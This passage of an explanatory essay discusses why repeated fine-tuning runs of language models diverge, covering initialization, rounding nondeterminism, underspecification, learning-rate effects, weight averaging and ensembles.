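The starting values also affect which learning rates work. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, compared the usual scheme with the reverse, in which A starts at zero and B is random. The usual scheme did better on average, and their analysis suggests it allows larger learning rates before the outputs become unstable. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) reports that starting both matrices with non-zero values makes LoRA less sensitive to a poorly chosen learning rate,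 especially one that is too small. Both papers compare schemes, whereas a new seed only redraws the random numbers within one scheme. Researchers could measure the effect of redrawing A by keeping the data order fixed, much as Dodge and colleagues did with BERT's final layer.

Even two runs with the same seed can differ, because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,234 rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) has an example with eight numbers whose sum takes 102 different values depending on the order.

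Graphics processors divide long sums among many cores, so the order of additions can change. When a finished model generates text, its answers can vary because the software divides the sums differently for batches of different sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab found that the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result every time, which rules out the common explanation that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

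In one test, Qwen3-235B generated 1,000 responses to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with greedy decoding, and 80 of them were distinct. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of that software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

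All of that variation came from a single set of weights. Training has another source of variation, because a common method of computing gradients for the attention layers does add results in whatever order the cores finish. Repeating a run with the same seed can therefore produce slightly different gradients. Thinking Machines Lab did not measure how far such runs drift apart. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, repeating a pretraining run with its original seed changed the models' refusals almost as much as using a new seed did. Rounding may be enough to cause that, but instruction tuning is much shorter than pretraining, so small differences have less time to grow.

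### Equally good fits that disagree elsewhere

These early differences can persist through training because many settings of a large network's weights fit the data well. Networks with different settings can behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

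A model with two weights can show how this works. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁ and x₂ are equal and the right answer is their shared value. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the examples perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A run that starts at (0.2, 0) ends at (0.6, 0.4), and one that starts at (0, 0.2) ends at (0.4, 0.6). Given the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 0.6 and the second predicts 0.4, so with a cutoff of 0.5 they give opposite answers.

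Adding one training example with unequal inputs would help, but adding more of the existing kind would not. Something similar may explain why the Turkish chat model's refusals became the same across seeds after its developers added a missing kind of example.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found this kind of disagreement in real models. They trained BERT on the inference task RTE for 20 passes with different seeds. Ten successful runs brought the training loss close to zero, but their accuracy on held-out questions differed noticeably. Over 25 runs, the standard deviation in accuracy was 2.7 points, equivalent to seven or eight of the 278 test questions.

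The evidence is less direct for instruction tuning. Itzhak and colleagues' OLMo copies differed in their biases despite nearly equal MMLU accuracy. Underspecification would produce this result, but nearly equal test accuracy does not show that the copies fitted the training responses equally well. Developers also usually stop instruction tuning after a few passes through the data, long before the loss reaches zero, so some differences between copies may come from stopping early rather than from reaching different but equally good final settings.

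### Runs that never learn the task

Underspecification cannot explain the BERT runs that did no better than always giving the most common answer, because those runs did not fit their training data at all. Researchers had blamed such failures on small datasets or catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a model learned earlier.

Mosbach and colleagues found that neither explanation holds. The failed runs had forgotten some of their pretraining, mostly in the top layers, but they had not learned the new task. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss of a model that gives two possible answers equal probability. To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples. Many more runs failed with the usual three passes over the data, but almost all the failures disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets. Small datasets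 had caused failures mainly because three passes over them took so few steps.

In a failed run, the gradients in the lower layers became very small early on and stayed that way, so only the top layers kept changing. In a successful run they were also small at first, but grew after about 70 steps and were nearly 100 times larger by the end. Mosbach and colleagues traced the problem to overly large early steps. The original BERT recipe left out a part of the Adam training algorithm called bias correction, which multiplies the learning rate at step t by

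√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

This factor is 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. Without it, the tenth step is more than six times as large as it should be. Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes. The table shows means and standard deviations over 25 seeds.

| BERT recipe | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 passes | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
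| With bias correction, 20 passes | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

The original recipe's RTE figures understate the problem. Always giving the most common answer scores 53%, so most of those runs had failed. Their scores look fairly consistent because the runs failed in the same way.

This explanation may not fully apply to instruction tuning. Mosbach and colleagues tested only BERT and two similar models, each with a newly added classification layer that instruction tuning doesn't need. Common versions of Adam also now include bias correction. Still, evidence from larger models supports the broader point that steps of the wrong size can determine whether a run succeeds.

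### Training near a threshold

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) reports runs that split between success and failure. The researchers used a form of LoRA to train Llama-2-7B on 10,000 Yelp reviews, each labelled positive or negative, then repeated the training with 40% of the labels reversed. The table below, from the paper, gives accuracy on the same correctly labelled test.

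| Seed | Trained on correct labels, % | Trained with 40% wrong labels, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| 22 | 94.5 | 83.5 |
| 7 | 94.0 | 27.2 |
| 42 (main experiment) | 94.1 | 85.1 |

The first three rows are the repeats, in which one model lost nothing, one lost 11 points and one collapsed. The researchers conclude that 40% is close to a critical threshold, where the seed can decide whether training reaches a good solution or fails. This is plausible because, if the errors are random, 60 of every 100 examples push the model towards the right answer and 40 push it the other way. The net push of 20 is a fifth of what correct labels would give, so chance in the data order has more influence. The signal may have been even weaker, because the researchers also tried reversing the labels of especially influential examples, which lowered GPT-2's accuracy to 75.5%, compared with 82.3% for random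 examples.

Seed 7's score is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have learned to reverse some answers, or it may have written something other than a label, which also counts as wrong. Before any tuning, Llama-2 scored only 1.1%.

Three repeats at one noise level cannot establish a threshold. If there is one, the spread between seeds should be small at low noise and grow sharply near 40%, but the researchers did not repeat the runs at 20% or 30%. On a question-answering task, Llama-2 scored 79.0 with 20% wrong answers, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%, so the seed may already matter a great deal at 30%. These experiments also used task-specific fine-tuning, and few instruction datasets contain so many wrong answers.

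### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate can have a similarly abrupt effect in instruction tuning. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base after SFT at four learning rates on 384,000 examples of written-out reasoning. The scores are percentages correct on two US mathematics competitions.

| Learning rate | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
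|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 3.5 | 27.0 |
| 0.000001 | 4.8 | 26.4 |
| 0.00001 | 1.3 | 13.6 |
| 0.0001 | 11.3 | 37.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

At the best learning rate, training added 10.5 points on AMC. A rate ten times higher destroyed the model's ability, and one ten times lower left it worse than before training. Each rate has only one score, so the dip at 0.00001 could be a real effect or one bad run. If a tenfold change in rate can turn success into failure, a recipe with a rate near the boundary might succeed with some seeds and fail with others, but testing that would take repeated runs at each rate.

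The best learning rate also depends on how the computer stores the weights, so two teams that use the same published rate with different number formats are not really following the same recipe. In BF16, a 16-bit format, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, trained different numbers of a model's layers on data including the Tülu 3 set. The best rate fell in proportion to the number of layers trained when they kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, but only with the square root of that number when they updated BF16 weights directly. Going from 1 layer to 16 would divide the best rate by 16 in the first case and by 4 in the second.

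The effect of a poorly tuned learning rate can also be mistaken for something else. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, tested whether it hurts to pretrain with one training algorithm and fine-tune with another. They pretrained 1.2-billion-weight models with mixtures of AdamW, a version of Adam, and a newer algorithm called Muon, then instruction-tuned them on the Tülu 3 data with three seeds. Matching the algorithms made no consistent difference, and the effects were about as large as the noise between seeds. When they continued pretraining instead, matching seemed to help at a fixed learning rate, but the advantage disappeared once they tuned the rate for each combination.

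Batch size is hard to separate from learning rate. In simple gradient descent, a step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the batch's average gradient. The random error in that average shrinks with the square root of the batch size B, so each step adds noise in proportion to η/√B. Training on N examples takes N/B steps, and independent errors accumulate with the square root of their number, which makes the total noise proportional to

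√(N/B) × η/√B = η√N / B

Reducing the batch from 256 examples to 4 at the same learning rate would multiply this noise by 64. The calculation ignores corrections by later steps and Adam's rescaling of its steps, but it shows why batch size and learning rate need tuning together. *Neurograf v1* (2026) tested seven batch sizes from 4 to 256 for its Romanian language models at a fixed learning rate, and 64 worked best. As the paper notes, this identifies the best combination tested, not the best batch size in general.

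### What averaging the weights can test

These explanations make different predictions about what happens between two finished models. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the lists of weights of two runs, then

θ(a) = (1 − a)θ₁ + aθ₂

moves in a straight line from the first model to the second as a goes from 0 to 1. The runs have linear mode connectivity if the loss along this line stays as low as at its ends. Runs that merely settled at different points of one low-loss region should be connected, so a model halfway between them should work. If one run failed or found a separate solution, the halfway model may be much worse than either.

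If a model has one weight w and its loss is (w − 5)², runs that end at 4 and 7 have losses of 1 and 4, and their average, 5.5, has a loss of 0.25. If the loss is instead (w² − 1)², runs that end at −1 and 1 both have a loss of 0, but their average, 0, has a loss of 1. Mosbach and colleagues found a similar barrier of higher loss between failed and successful BERT runs on all three tasks they examined.

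*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, collects further evidence from small models. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task are often not connected, while copies of RoBERTa, which was pretrained for much longer, are. Connected copies of BERT also tended to respond similarly to unfamiliar kinds of examples. The post suggests that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less dependent on chance, and that the largest language models, which had been trained on most of their data only once, might behave more like BERT.

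Zhao and colleagues' results allow a rough check on instruction tuning. The standard deviation between seeds averaged 0.38 points for models pretrained on 24 billion tokens and 0.33 points for those pretrained on 193 billion, so eight times as much pretraining barely changed the spread. However, a comparison with three seeds per setting could easily miss a moderate effect, and the spread in scores is only an indirect sign of whether models are connected.

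### Model soups

Averaging weights into a model soup is a practical version of this test. *LiNeS* (2024) describes the original method, which Wortsman and colleagues published in 2022. They fine-tuned one pretrained image model several times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights, which raised accuracy without making the final model slower or larger. A uniform soup averages every run. A greedy soup starts with the best run and adds each of the others only if it helps. The uniform soup is the stricter test of connectivity, because a greedy soup can leave out any run that would make the average worse.

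The developers of the OLMo models averaged separate midtraining runs, with these results on their mathematics tests:

| Model | Separate runs | Average of their weights |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 40.4, 41.4, 40.8 | 41.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 51.6, 51.9, 51.5, 51.9 | 53.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 66.8, 65.4 | 69.7 |

The average beat every run that went into it, which would be very unlikely if the runs lay in separate regions. However, the gains were largest in mathematics, and on MMLU the averaged OLMo 2 7B model was no better than the best run in it. For instruction tuning, the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think is a weighted average of two models trained with different learning rates. The developers chose it from several candidates, so it shows that such averages can work but not how often. Tülu 3's best averaged models did not clearly beat the best single run, but their performance did not collapse either.

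Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied averaging in more detail in *Trajectory Soup*. They midtrained a model with 7.9 billion weights in several branches that differed in data order, learning rate or other settings. Even after they averaged several checkpoints within each branch, moving along the line between two branches' weights lowered the loss further. They then put the resulting models through identical SFT.

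| What they averaged | Score after midtraining | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one run | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Final checkpoints of three runs | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Best checkpoints of several runs, same total training as one run | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Best checkpoints of several full-length runs | 68.96 | 61.52 |

The gains are small. Each row shows the best configuration tried, with only one score after SFT, so a 0.4-point lead after SFT could be partly luck. The pattern across branches is more informative. Among ten pairs of branches, those whose weights had moved in more different directions tended to gain more from averaging, with a correlation of −0.80 between similarity of direction and gain. The pairs came from only five branches, so they are not independent.

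Huang and colleagues also derived what averaging can remove. Near the bottom of a low-loss region, a run's excess loss has a part B that all runs share and a part V that comes from chance. In simplified form, averaging N independent runs leaves

excess loss = B + V/N

If B is 0.06 and V is 0.04, one run has an excess loss of 0.10 and an average of four has 0.07. Averaging more runs cannot bring it below 0.06. The formula assumes that all the runs are in the same region, and Huang and colleagues made this more likely by excluding any branch whose training loss was more than 1% above the baseline's. Because of this exclusion, their results provide little evidence about runs that fail.

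A soup may also succeed simply because averaging shrinks the changes made by fine-tuning. If two runs change the weights by equal amounts but in partly different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, their average is 13% closer to the original model than either run. A smaller change may preserve more of the original model's knowledge. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes methods that work with a single fine-tuned model, including LiNeS, which rescales the changes layer by layer to reduce forgetting. Researchers could test this explanation by shrinking one run's changes by 13% and comparing the result with the soup.

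Averaging models with different strengths gives mixed results. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) averaged two versions of its model, each trained for different behaviour. The average beat both on two agent tests, fell between them on a third and scored slightly below the better one on a fourth. The paper treats averaging as a way to balance abilities, not as a guaranteed improvement.

With LoRA, researchers have to multiply each run's two matrices together before averaging across runs. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one run has B = 2 and A = 3 while another has B = −2 and A = −3. Both runs change the weight by 6. Averaging the Bs and the As separately gives zero for each, which removes the change. This could look like a barrier between the runs when there is none.

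### Ensembles

An ensemble keeps the models separate and averages their predictions. If two models give a token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the ensemble gives it 0.7. The models don't have to share a low-loss region, but running five of them takes about five times as much compute as running one. Pecher and colleagues have combined ensembling with noisy interpolation, which adds random noise to weights and then averages them, to make fine-tuned text classifiers more stable with less compute.

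Comparing an ensemble with a soup of the same models would also help separate the explanations. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning models would suit this test because one of the three seeds scored well below the others. If averaging the weak copy with a strong one produced a model worse than either, while an ensemble of the two still worked, the weak copy probably ended up in a different region. If the averaged weights worked as well as the ensemble, it is more likely that the seed moved the model within one region and that the lower score came from a shift such as answering "unknown" too readily.
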